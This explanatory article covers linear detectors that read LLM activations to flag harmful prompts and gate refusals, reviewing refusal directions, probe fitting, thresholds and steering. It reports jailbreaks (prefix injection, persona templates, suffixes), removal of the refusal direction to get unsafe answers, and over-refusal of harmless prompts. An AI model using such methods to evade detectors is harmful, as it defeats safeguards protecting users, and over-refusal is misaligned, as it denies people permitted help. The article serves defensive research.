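# Robustness of linear refusal detectors to changes in the prompt

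## What is a linear refusal detector?

Developers train chat models to answer ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones. A linear refusal detector is a small classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers a model computes while processing a prompt, and flags the prompt if the sum is above a threshold. The surrounding system can then block the answer, pass the prompt to a slower check, or push the model into refusing.

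These detectors add little computation because they use numbers the model already computes. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports an extra time of about 4 milliseconds. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) uses linear detectors of the same family in a production-grade defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get answers the model would otherwise refuse. The detectors score the exchange token by token while the answer streams out.

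The detector works on numbers that the model computes from the user's text. That computation is long and nonlinear, and a one-word edit may change the numbers a little or a lot. The detector's robustness to changes in wording therefore depends as much on the model as on the detector itself.

### From text to activations

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a second step, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, processes each token's vector separately. Neither step overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there:

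x′ = x + Attention(x and the vectors of earlier tokens)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

This running sum is the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the stream as a shared communication channel because every layer reads from it and writes to it. In a typical mid-sized model, such as the 32-layer one in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), each activation is a list of 4,096 numbers.

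Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token's activation can reflect the whole prompt, and many detectors read the activation there. Chat models wrap the user's instruction in a template, which usually puts a few formatting tokens between the instruction and the answer. A detector can read the activation at the last token of the instruction or at one of these post-instruction tokens, and the choice matters a good deal.

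### Why a concept can be a direction

A weighted sum can only detect a concept if the concept lies along a line in activation space. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that many concepts do. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) traces its appeal to the old finding that the word vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". If the same difference separates many such pairs, that difference is a direction for gender, and a word's position along it measures how masculine or feminine the word is.

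The strong form of the hypothesis, that models represent every feature as a direction, is false. Some models represent the days of the week as a circle. The weak form, that some features are directions, is well supported, but it has to be checked for each feature. The result also depends on how the feature is labelled. When researchers trained linear classifiers on a model of the board game Othello to tell black stones from white, accuracy was 62% to 75%. It rose to 99% when the labels instead separated the current player's stones from the opponent's. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity is meaningful only for a stated model, layer, feature definition and dataset.

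There is good evidence that a linear direction can separate harmful requests from benign ones. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* found such a direction in each of 12 models from four architectural families, and 100 labelled examples per class were enough to fit it.

### The refusal direction

The best-known direction of this kind comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. Their recipe, the difference in means, is short. Run the model on a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones, record the activation at a chosen layer and token, average within each set, and subtract:

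r = mean activation on harmful prompts − mean activation on harmless prompts

Each set contained 128 instructions. Each combination of layer and post-instruction token gives a candidate r. All the candidates were tested on a separate validation set, and the one that best controlled refusal without otherwise disturbing the model was kept.

They then intervened on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In one experiment, they removed the direction by subtracting from every activation its component along r. Models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions then refused far fewer and produced unsafe answers. In the other experiment, they added r to the activations on 100 harmless instructions, and the models began refusing them. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous.

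This is causal evidence about behaviour, since changing the activation along r changes refusal. It does not measure how well a threshold along r sorts prompts, which determines how well a detector works. Arditi and colleagues also called their work an existence proof and warned that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. They briefly examined one adversarial suffix, a string chosen by search and appended to a prompt, and showed that text alone can suppress activation along the direction. Later work, such as *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), found several refusal directions rather than one.

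The basic result has held up in newer models. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, built a related direction from pairs of harm-related and neutral words and tested it in eight models from the Qwen3.5, Llama 3.2, Gemma 4 and Phi-4 families. Adding the direction raised the refusal rate by 4 to 39 percentage points. Subtracting it on prompts with an inserted harm word lowered the rate by 9 to 28 points. Random directions of equal length changed the rate by at most 2 points.

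### Score, boundary and margin

A linear probe is a classifier that gives an activation h the score

s(h) = w·h + b

Here w is a vector with one weight for each number in h, w·h is the sum of each number times its weight, and b is a constant. Training chooses w and b so that examples labelled harmful score high and those labelled harmless score low. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) follows the usual convention, in which a score above zero counts as a detection. Subtracting any other threshold from b gives an equivalent detector with a threshold of zero. A detector built on the refusal direction has the same form, with w = r and b equal to minus the chosen cutoff.

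The activations that score exactly zero form the boundary. In two dimensions it is a line, in three a plane, and in thousands a hyperplane, always at right angles to w. The distance from an activation to the boundary is its margin:

margin = |w·h + b| / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) gives the standard proof that no shorter move reaches the boundary, and that the shortest one runs straight along w or against it.

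In a made-up model, each activation has two numbers, and the activations average (3.5, 3) on harmful prompts and (0.5, −1) on harmless ones. The difference in means is r = (3, 4), which has length 5. The cutoff is halfway between the two means, at (2, 1). The dot product of r with that point is 3×2 + 4×1 = 10, so b = −10.

Suppose a harmful prompt has activation (4, 2). Its score is 12 + 8 − 10 = 10, so the detector flags it, and its margin is 10/5 = 2. The shortest step to the boundary is (−1.2, −1.6), which has length 2 and ends at (2.8, 0.4). The step (4, −3) is longer, with length 5, but the score at the new activation (8, −1) is still 24 − 4 − 10 = 10, because only the part of a step along w changes the score.

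Doubling both w and b doubles every raw score but changes no decision or margin. The raw score is therefore not a distance, and raw scores from two different probes can't be compared directly.

A change that moves the activation by less than the margin cannot change the detector's decision. Applying this guarantee to edits of the text requires a bound on how far a given edit can move the activation.

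### What the detector tracks

A detector can track whether a request is harmful, whether the model will refuse it, or whether the prompt is a jailbreak. These properties usually occur together, but not in the cases where a detector would be most useful. A plainly worded harmful request is not a jailbreak. The model may refuse a harmless question because it contains an alarming word. A successful jailbreak contains a harmful request that the model does not refuse.

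Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used the mismatched cases to find out what the activations encode. They took refused harmful instructions and accepted harmless ones as two reference clusters, then checked which cluster the mismatched cases were closer to. At the last token of the instruction, harmful requests that the model had accepted were closer to the harmful cluster, and harmless requests that it had refused were closer to the harmless one. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the template, the activations instead grouped by whether the model went on to refuse or accept. The difference in means at the first position gives a harmfulness direction, and at the second a refusal direction. In Llama 2, they report a cosine of only about 0.1 between the two directions, so they are close to perpendicular.

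Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusal alone cannot show that the two differ. Zhao and colleagues therefore appended a question asking the model to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the request could cause harm. For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction flipped the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

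A reader on the forum LessWrong pointed out that "No" is a proper answer in this test, not a refusal. Zhao and colleagues replied that "refusal direction" is mainly a functional name for a direction that brings out refusal-like words. This ambiguity does not affect the harmfulness half of the result, which matters more for detection.

Evidence from training supports the same conclusion. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He et al., 2026) compared 18 models before and after the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Linear probes could already pick out harmful prompts before that training and did not systematically improve after it, but the MLP steps contributed more to refusal on harmful prompts after training in all 18 models.

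Zhao and colleagues lean toward detectors that measure harmfulness rather than refusal, because some jailbreaks in their tests lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal largely intact. On persuasion-style jailbreaks of the model Qwen2, their harmfulness-based detector was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained to screen content.

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how three jailbreak methods affect refusal and harmfulness in Llama 3.1 8B. A persona-based method lowered only refusal, a method that rewrote the request lowered only harmfulness, and a method that hid the request in code lowered both. By these measurements, a detector built on either the refusal or the harmfulness direction alone would be weak against two of the three methods. In this model, the two directions are most similar around layer 12 and become less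 similar in the late layers.

The examples used to build a detector matter as much as the formula. Contrasting harmful with harmless prompts, using activations at the end of the instruction, produces something close to a harm detector. A detector built from refused and answered prompts, using activations after the template, predicts whether the model will refuse, so it will miss a harmful prompt whenever the model is about to comply.

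### How to measure a detector

The detection rate is the share of harmful prompts that a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. To compare detectors fairly, researchers often fix the false positive rate, say at 1%, and report the detection rate at that setting.

Even a 1% false positive rate can produce many false alarms when harmful prompts are rare. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful and the detector catches 90% of harmful prompts, then out of 100,000 prompts it correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags 999, or about eleven false alarms for every correct flag.

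AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A detector can have a high AUROC and still perform poorly at low false positive rates. For example, if a tenth of harmless prompts score above every harmful prompt and the rest score below them all, AUROC is 0.9, but the detector catches no harmful prompts at a false positive rate of 1%.

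*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that, on a set of prompts independent of the training data, probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that merely sounded harmful. A threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another.

Attack success rate measures the whole system. It is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer and, if there is a detector, are not flagged. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that rates from different studies often cannot be compared because the studies use different requests, different counting rules or different judges of which answers count. For example, an attack that works one time in ten scores 10% if each request gets one try, but about 65% if each gets ten independent tries and a single success is enough.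 *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026), a study of safety across 18 languages, counts any coherent response that its judge does not class as a refusal, which is a looser standard than requiring a harmful answer.

### Who changes the prompt

An input perturbation is any edit to the prompt's text. Most people who make one are not attacking anything.

| Kind of edit | Who might make it |
|---|---|
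| Swapping a word, or a typo | Any user; testers |
| Paraphrase | Users who retry after a refusal; attackers |
| Translation, mixed languages or a different script | Multilingual users; attackers |
| Added text, such as a document, a story or earlier conversation | Users; application developers; attackers |
| Disguise, such as a persona or code | Mostly attackers and professional testers |
| A string found by automated search | Attackers and researchers, often with a copy of the model |

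Zhang and colleagues took harmless prompts that models refused and replaced one word with a synonym that kept the meaning. Refusal rates fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing an unimportant word changed the rates by at most 2 points. These figures describe the models' refusals, not a detector's flags, but a detector reads the same activations.

Deliberate attackers differ mainly in their access to the model. Some can only send prompts and read replies, which is the setting Chua and colleagues assume. Others have the model's weights and can compute its activations. In a transfer attack, the attacker develops a prompt on one model and tries it on another. The hardest case for a defender is an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows about the detector and edits the prompt to get past it.

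Robustness concerns edits that change a prompt's wording but leave the request the same. After such an edit, a detector can fail by missing a harmful prompt it previously caught or by flagging a harmless one because of a single word. If an edit turns a harmless request into a harmful one, the score should rise, so that change is not a failure.

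## How are these detectors built and used to gate refusals?

To build a linear refusal detector, a developer collects labelled prompts, picks a layer and token to read, fits the weights w and sets a threshold, leaving the language model unchanged. Each of these choices affects which prompts the detector gets wrong.

### Labelled prompts

Any consistent difference between the harmful and harmless examples can affect w, even if it has nothing to do with harm. Isaac Llorente-Saguer reports an extreme case in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*. The harmful prompts for fitting came from AdvBench, a standard set of 520 harmful instructions, and the benign ones came from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. Every AdvBench prompt ends with a full stop, but hardly any Alpaca prompt does. A classifier that used only the final punctuation reached an AUROC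 above 0.99, so Llorente-Saguer removed that punctuation before fitting anything.

Jailbreak templates can mislead a detector in the same way. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) trained a detector on plain harmful and benign prompts, then tested it on harmless questions wrapped in jailbreak text. It flagged 78% of them on Falcon-Mamba 7B, and the same kind of detector flagged all of them on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and the hybrid model Zamba2. Adding wrapped harmless prompts to the training set, labelled harmless, cut the rate on Falcon-Mamba to zero, and the detector still flagged every harmful prompt. This fix worked on every model they tried except Zamba2, where one of two detectors still flagged every wrapped harmless prompt.

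The number of examples matters less than their variety. In Llorente-Saguer's tests, the difference in means stopped improving at about 50 examples per class. Harmless prompts that sound alarming or carry jailbreak text take more effort to collect than everyday instructions, but they are the ones a deployed detector is likely to get wrong.

### Layer and token position

Developers usually choose the layer that does best on a separate validation set. Llorente-Saguer used a validation set of 50 harmful and 50 benign prompts. In three of the four model families the choice hardly mattered, because AUROC was above 0.92 from the early layers onward. In Qwen2.5, which has 24 layers, AUROC fell below 0.80 across layers 2 to 20, so a middle layer would have made a poor detector. Llorente-Saguer selected layer 22 for that model.

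The token position has a larger effect. On four chat models, detectors that read the last token caught 90.8% of harmful prompts at a 1% false positive rate when the prompt was inside the chat template, and 69.3% when it was not. Without the template, detectors that used the maximum of each activation dimension across all the prompt's tokens caught 81.3%.

The last token of the template looks like the best place to read activations, at least on plainly worded prompts. But Zhao and colleagues found that activations there also reflect whether the model is about to refuse, so a detector at that position may do worse on a jailbreak the model is about to accept. Taking the maximum over tokens is somewhat less accurate on plain prompts but depends less on whether the model is about to refuse. When Llorente-Saguer tested versions of the models whose weights other developers had edited to remove the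 refusal direction, the AUROC of the maximum-based detectors stayed within 0.003 of its value on the original models.

The two positions give almost unrelated directions, about 73° apart at the same layer. When Llorente-Saguer removed the last-token direction from the activations and refitted the maximum-based detectors, their AUROC changed by at most 0.02. So two detectors with similar benchmark scores may be measuring different things.

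### Fitting the weights

The simplest choice for w is the difference in means, which needs no optimisation and takes less than a millisecond to compute. It is also the best linear direction if the activations spread equally in every direction and by the same amount in both classes. But real activations vary much more along some directions than others, and the difference in means doesn't account for this.

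The made-up model from the previous section shows how much ignoring variance can reduce the separation between classes. There the difference in means was r = (3, 4). Suppose that within each class the first number has a variance of 1 and the second, independently, a variance of 16. Along r, the average scores of the two classes are 3×3 + 4×4 = 25 apart and the standard deviation within a class is √(9×1 + 16×16), or about 16.3, so the gap is only 1.5 standard deviations. Dividing each weight by the variance of its number gives w = (3, 0.25). The gap is then 3×3 + 0.25×4 = 10 and the standard deviation is √(9×1 + 0.0625×16), or about 3.2, so the classes are 3.2 standard deviations apart.

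This correction is Fisher's linear discriminant, whose general form is

w = Σ⁻¹ (harmful mean − harmless mean)

where Σ is the matrix of variances and covariances within the classes. For an activation of 4,096 numbers, Σ has more than 8 million distinct entries, far too many to estimate from a few hundred prompts without simplifying assumptions.

Logistic regression avoids estimating Σ. It turns the score s into a probability of harm, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and adjusts w and b to make the training labels as probable as possible. Prompts that already score far on the correct side contribute almost nothing, so the fit depends mostly on prompts near the boundary. When each activation has more numbers than there are training examples, some hyperplane almost always separates the training set perfectly, and the weights would grow without limit. Developers add a penalty on large weights to prevent this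 overfitting. Bosco and Srinivasan fitted their detector this way, after rescaling every number in the activation to have the same spread.

A third method optimises the ranking that AUROC measures. AUROC itself jumps whenever a harmful–benign pair changes order, so it has no useful gradient. Llorente-Saguer replaced the jump with a smooth curve and maximised

U(w) = average over all pairs of σ(w·(h⁺ − h⁻))

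where h⁺ is a harmful activation, h⁻ a benign one, and σ the same S-shaped function that logistic regression uses. With 100 examples per class there are 10,000 pairs. The search started from the difference in means and finished only about 9° away on average. Across 12 models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters, that small turn raised average AUROC from 0.975 to 0.982, and detection at a 1% false positive rate from 70.6% to 79.7%. The method costs more computation and needs more examples, since it was still improving at 100 per class. It also gives every pair equal weight, although only the highest-scoring benign prompts matter at a strict threshold.

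A developer with very few labels for a new model can reuse a direction from an older one. Bosco and Srinivasan ran Llama 3.1 8B and Falcon-Mamba on the same prompts, fitted a map between their activations, and used it to transfer Llama's direction to Falcon-Mamba. They compared this with a direction fitted directly to Falcon-Mamba, using the same small number of Falcon-Mamba labels for each. On a category of harm that the labels didn't cover, the transferred direction caught 74.2% of harmful prompts at a 5% false positive rate, while the directly fitted one caught 62.8%. The transferred direction had no such advantage on categories the labels covered.

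### Setting the threshold

A developer can set the threshold by fixing the false positive rate, which means scoring a set of benign prompts and placing the cutoff so that, say, 1% of them are above it. The result then depends on very few prompts, only seven or eight in Llorente-Saguer's evaluation set of 750 benign prompts. For one version of Qwen2.5, the measured detection rate was 71.8%, with a 95% confidence interval from 45.5% to 84.0%. A false positive rate of 0.1% would be less than one prompt in that set, so estimating it properly would take thousands more.

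Another way to choose the threshold is to maximise the F1 score, as Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) did in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*. F1 is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the precision, which is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful. It balances missed harmful prompts against false positives, but the balance depends on how common harmful prompts are in the data. Half the prompts in their training set were harmful. On such a set, a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate has a precision of about 95%. If only one prompt in a thousand is harmful, the same detector's precision falls below 2%. A threshold chosen by F1 on balanced data is therefore likely to flag too many harmless prompts in ordinary traffic.

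### What AUROC hides

Llorente-Saguer also used the same prompts to test three models trained to screen content and Latent Guard, the harmfulness-based detector of Zhao and colleagues. The table converts the published rates into approximate counts out of 670 harmful prompts. Every row allows seven or eight false alarms among the 750 benign prompts.

| Detector | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught | Harmful prompts missed |
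|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (7B) | 0.998 | 667 | 3 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 0.994 | 624 | 46 |
| Linear, optimised ranking (average of 12 models) | 0.982 | 534 | 136 |
| Linear, difference in means (average of 12 models) | 0.975 | 473 | 197 |
| Latent Guard | 0.959 | 386 | 284 |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 0.939 | 204 | 466 |

ShieldGemma, a classifier with 9 billion parameters, has an AUROC of 0.94 but detects only 30% of harmful prompts at this threshold. Both can be true because AUROC is the share of harmful–benign pairs in which the harmful prompt scores higher. The set contains 670 × 750 = 502,500 pairs. If eight benign prompts outscored each of the 466 missed harmful prompts, and every other pair was in the right order, only 3,728 pairs (0.7%) would be wrong and the AUROC would be 0.993.

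The threshold that flags only 1% of benign prompts is high mostly because some of those prompts sound harmful. A third of the benign set came from XSTest, a collection of safe questions with alarming wording. ShieldGemma caught 80% to 95% of harmful prompts, depending on their source, when the benign set was only Alpaca's everyday instructions, but 15% to 31% when it was only XSTest. A few high-scoring safe questions raise the threshold above the scores of most harmful prompts.

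Two of the dedicated classifiers clearly beat the linear detectors, but they need a separate run of a large model, which takes 50 to 90 milliseconds. A linear detector adds about 4 milliseconds to a run that is happening anyway. All of these figures come from single English prompts with clean wording. Llorente-Saguer did not test adversarial suffixes and names them as a likely weak point.

### Steering when the detector fires

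A system can steer the model into refusing a flagged prompt by adding a refusal vector to the model's activations while it writes its answer. *AlphaSteer* (2025) gives the operation as h′ = h + λr, where h is the activation, r is the refusal vector, and λ sets the strength. Applying this to every prompt makes the model refuse harmless requests too.

Lee, Padhi and colleagues made the addition conditional. Their method, conditional activation steering, uses a condition vector c to decide whether to act and a refusal vector v to act with:

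h′ = h + f · α · v

Here α is the strength, and f is 1 if the prompt meets the condition and 0 if not. The steps are:

1. The model processes the prompt. At one chosen layer, the system projects the activation h onto c.
2. It computes the cosine similarity between h and that projection.
3. It compares the similarity with a threshold θ and sets f to 1 or 0.
4. If f is 1, it adds α·v at a chosen set of layers for every token the model then generates. It doesn't repeat the check.

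The vectors c and v come from different data. For c, the researchers generated 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories, paired each with a harmless Alpaca instruction, and averaged each prompt's activations over its tokens. They then took the first principal component, the direction along which the centred activations vary most. This method ignores the harmful and harmless labels, so the component captures harm only if harm is the largest source of variation in the set. For v, they took 100 ordinary instructions, attached typical refusing and complying openings to each, and compared the activations on the openings.

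This condition is similar to a linear probe, but its boundary is a cone around c instead of a hyperplane. This is because the cosine between h and its projection on c equals |h·c| / (‖h‖‖c‖), which depends on the direction of h but not its length. The margin formula for a linear probe therefore doesn't carry over directly. The researchers also passed the projection through a squashing function to make the behaviour more predictable. They used a grid search to choose the layer, θ, and whether "harmful" meant above or below θ. For the model Hermes 2 Pro, the search selected layer 7 and a similarity below 0.048, so the system applied steering to the prompts least aligned with the condition vector.

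On unseen prompts, Hermes 2 Pro's refusal rate rose from 19.3% to 83.3% for harmful requests and from 1.0% to 2.4% for harmless ones. Qwen 1.5 Chat's rose from 45.8% to 90.7% for harmful requests and from 0% to 2.2% for harmless ones. Changing θ made the gate stricter or looser without retraining. But the harmless test prompts were again Alpaca's everyday instructions, which are easy for any detector to tell apart from harmful requests. The researchers also warn that results are very sensitive to the layer, the threshold and the direction of comparison.

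### Gating across four architectures

Bosco and Srinivasan tested a similar detect-then-gate loop on jailbroken prompts and on models that are not transformers. These models included Falcon-Mamba, a state-space model that carries information from token to token in a running state instead of using attention. They also included RWKV-6, a recurrent model with a different update rule, and Zamba2, which mixes state-space layers with attention.

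The detector scores the prompt once, and if the probability of harm is above the threshold, the system adds a refusal direction to the activations for the whole answer. The detector does not check each generated token, because the tokens that follow a flagged prompt also score as harmful and would keep triggering the gate. The refusal direction is a difference in means rather than the detector's own weights, which separate harmful prompts well but do not produce refusals when added to the activations.

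The main test was prefix injection, a known jailbreak that tries to fix how the model's reply begins.

| Model | Architecture | Attack success without gate | With gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba | State-space | 98.0% | 5.0% |
| Mistral 7B | Transformer | 98.0% | 14.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Transformer | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| RWKV-6 | Recurrent | 47.5% | 27.5% |
| Zamba2, steered at attention output | Hybrid | 31.7% | 0.0% |
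| Zamba2, steered at state-space output | Hybrid | 31.7% | 5.0% |

These results depend on where the researchers estimated the steering direction, but little or not at all on where they added it. They estimated it at what they call the write site, which is the output of each block before the model adds that output to the residual stream. A control experiment kept the size of the push fixed and varied both locations. On Falcon-Mamba, a direction estimated at the write site cut attack success to 6.0% whether they added it there or in the residual stream. With a direction estimated in the residual stream, attack success was 100%. On Mistral, attack success with a direction estimated at the write site was 15% when they added it there and 23% when they added it in the residual stream, compared with 48% for a direction estimated in the residual stream.

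Residual-stream steering did less badly than its 100% attack success rate suggests, because at that strength the text mostly broke down into repetition, which the automated judge counted as compliance. Much weaker steering along the same direction lowered attack success and kept the text coherent, but only within a narrow range of strengths. Conditional activation steering, which estimates its direction in the residual stream, also had a 100% attack success rate in the main comparison on Falcon-Mamba, but 41% at its best setting. These findings concern steering; detection worked well at either site, with near-perfect AUROC on the transformer's residual stream.

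### Gate or fixed refusal

Using a detector to control steering can reduce refusals of harmless prompts compared with steering on every prompt. Bosco and Srinivasan found that both approaches gave an attack success rate of 5.0% on Falcon-Mamba. But the model refused 86% of harmless questions with alarming wording when they steered on every prompt, and 12% when the detector controlled steering, the same as with no defence. This test favours the detector because its training included harmless questions of this kind.

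OR-Bench-hard, a harder set of harmless prompts, gave a fairer comparison between steering the model when the detector fires and the simplest alternative, returning a fixed refusal message. The undefended model already refused 32.5% of these prompts, and the detector wrongly flagged 21%. Total refusals rose to 47.5% with the fixed message and 46.3% with steering. Both methods cut attack success to zero in this comparison. Steering barely reduced refusals compared with the fixed message because the steered model still refused 94% of the wrongly flagged prompts.

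A fixed message works better for longer answers. On Falcon-Mamba, attack success was 5.0% for answers of up to 64 tokens but rose to 17.5% at 256 tokens, where only about a tenth of the answers were coherent. Bosco and Srinivasan found no strength that both stopped the attack and kept the text readable. On persona jailbreaks, which ask the model to play a character, answers often opened with a disclaimer and then drifted into helping. A fixed message doesn't have this problem at any length. They therefore present the gate as a test of where refusal can be read, not as a better defence.

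The limits of a gate follow from simple accounting:

attack success = m·a₀ + (1 − m)·a₁

Here m is the share of harmful prompts the detector misses, a₀ is the share of those missed prompts that get a harmful answer, and a₁ is the share of flagged prompts that still get a harmful answer after steering. Better steering can lower only a₁, and replying to flagged prompts with a fixed refusal already makes a₁ zero. If a detector missed 20% of harmful prompts and the model answered 98% of those, about 20% of attacks would succeed even if the refusal vector worked on every flagged prompt.

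A gate inherits its detector's errors, and steering can add more. On Mistral, the detector flagged every harmful prompt in a persona attack, yet steering raised attack success from 63.5% to 78.0%. The failure on RWKV-6 came from the detector, which flagged every harmful prompt in plain form but none of them inside a published persona template. The gate therefore never switched on, and the model's answers were identical to the undefended ones.

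## Does the boundary stay in place for different kinds of prompt?

A prompt's margin is its distance to a fixed boundary, but a developer estimates that boundary from a sample of prompts, and a different sample would give a different boundary. How far the boundary rotates depends on whether the developer draws new prompts of the same kind, switches to another kind of prompt, or reads the activations in another way.

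Researchers measure the turn by the cosine between the old and new directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The table collects measurements from *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, from Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *RAS*, and from *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*.

| What changes | Model | Cosine | Angle |
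|---|---|---|---|
| New sample from the same category | Gemma 2 9B | 0.956 to 0.990 (category averages) | 8° to 17° |
| Newly written set of similar prompts | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.939 (average) | 20° |
| Different benchmark | Gemma 2 9B | 0.70 (average) | 46° |
| Different category of refusal | Gemma 2 9B | −0.06 to 0.92 | 24° to 94° |
| Maximum over tokens instead of last token | Four small chat models | 0.30 (average) | 73° |

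### New samples of the same kind

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* computes each direction from only 32 prompts that the model should decline and 32 harmless ones, which is enough to determine the direction for a given category. The paper also compares a reference direction computed from nearly 20,000 prompts with directions from 100 small random samples. The cosine similarities averaged 0.96, and the lowest was 0.90.

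Huang and colleagues use refusal directions to check whether modified versions of a model still refuse harmful requests. They put together five sets of prompts, each with 11 harmful and 11 harmless ones, and computed a direction from each. The ten pairs of directions had cosines from 0.888 to 0.974. Slightly lower agreement is unsurprising because these sets are smaller and were put together separately to cover the same kind of prompt, rather than drawn at random from one pool. The result covers a single model.

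### What a 20° error does to a score

The effect of a 20° error depends on the component of the activation perpendicular to w, which is usually larger than the component along w. In Huang and colleagues' tests, harmful prompts had an average cosine of 0.35 with the direction built from their own prompt set. An activation of length 10 with that cosine has a component of 3.5 along w and 9.4 perpendicular to it.

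Let w have length 1 and set the threshold to zero, which is about halfway between the classes in their data. The activation then has a score of 3.5 and a margin of 3.5. Now tilt w by 20° towards a perpendicular vector u, also of length 1:

w′ = cos 20° · w + sin 20° · u ≈ 0.94w + 0.34u

new score = 0.94 × 3.5 + 0.34 × (h·u) ≈ 3.3 + 0.34 × (h·u)

The value of h·u can be anything from −9.4 to 9.4, depending on where u points.

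| Direction of the tilt | h·u | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the activation's perpendicular part | 9.4 | 6.5 |
| At right angles to it | 0 | 3.3 |
| Away from it | −9.4 | 0.1 |

In the last case the prompt and its activation are the same as before, but almost the whole margin has gone.

A tilt in a random direction would do little harm. With 4,096 dimensions, h·u would typically be about 9.4/√4096, or 0.15, which changes the score by only 0.05. But sampling error tends to tilt w toward the directions in which activations vary most between prompts, because the class averages are least certain there. A single activation can also have a large component in those directions.

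Resetting the threshold corrects part of the error. If every prompt has the same component along u, the tilt adds the same amount to every score, and a new threshold can offset it. If the component varies between prompts, the tilt changes the order of their scores, which a new threshold can't restore.

When Huang and colleagues scored harmful prompts with directions from the other prompt sets, the average cosine fell slightly, from 0.351 to 0.334. This 5% drop is close to the 6% drop that a 20° tilt causes when the tilt is at right angles to the activation's perpendicular part. Scores for individual prompts may have changed more than the average, which matters because a detector classifies each prompt separately.

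### Other categories of refusal

Models refuse for many reasons besides harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* covers 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, help with crimes, incomplete questions, requests for abilities the model lacks, and questions that treat the model as a person. The directions for hate speech and crime have a cosine similarity of 0.92. A general safety direction has cosine similarities of 0.51 to 0.73 with the other harm-related directions, but only 0.13 to 0.31 with the directions for missing information or abilities.

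Even the moderate cosines overstate how much the categories share, because ten of the 11 directions use the same pool of harmless prompts. If the average activations of two harmful sets and the harmless set are all equally far apart, the directions from the harmless average to the two harmful ones are 60° apart. Their cosine is then 0.5, although the harmful sets are no closer to each other than to the harmless one. Typical cosines in the study are 0.4 to 0.6. The XSTest direction is the only one with its own harmless prompts, which are safe questions that sound alarming. It also has the lowest cosine of all, −0.06 with the direction for incomplete questions.

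The researchers also computed a direction from harmless prompts the model accepted to harmless prompts it wrongly refused. Its cosine with the main harmful-versus-harmless direction was only about 0.10, so whatever makes the model refuse a harmless question contributes little to the score of a detector built on harmful prompts.

Yet steering along any of the 11 directions produced almost the same tradeoff. Stronger steering made the model refuse more of the prompts it should refuse, but also more of the harmless ones. Steering Gemma 2 9B along the crime direction made it refuse 98% of the prompts it should refuse and 66% of the harmless ones. The direction for questions that treat the model as a person needed twice the strength to reach similar rates, 100% and 66%. The directions differed mainly in how the model worded its refusals. With the crime direction, it cited safety or ethics in 88%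 of them, and with the other direction it cited the limits of being an AI in all of them.

Steering does not test how well a direction separates prompts, so this result does not show whether the 11 directions would work equally well in a detector.

The results of removing directions were less uniform. On a mixed test set, removing any single category's direction ended at most 14% of Gemma 2 9B's refusals, while removing the best direction built from a mix of categories ended 81%. In Qwen 7B, removing either of two single-category directions ended more than half. A varied training set is the safer choice for a detector too, since a developer can't know in advance whether one category's direction will work for the others.

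### Other ways of reading the activations

The maximum-based and last-token directions are almost unrelated, but Llorente-Saguer found that each still separated harmful from harmless prompts when applied to activations extracted by the other method, with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.99. A direction can separate the classes without being close to the best one, as long as it keeps the gap between them large relative to the spread within them.

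There is much less choice of direction within a single extraction method. When Llorente-Saguer removed the maximum-based direction from the activations and fitted a new detector to what remained, AUROC fell to 0.60 on average, and almost to chance in two Qwen models. Each method therefore recovers one dominant direction, which differs from one method to another. The description of a published "harm direction" is incomplete unless it gives the layer, token position and pooling rule.

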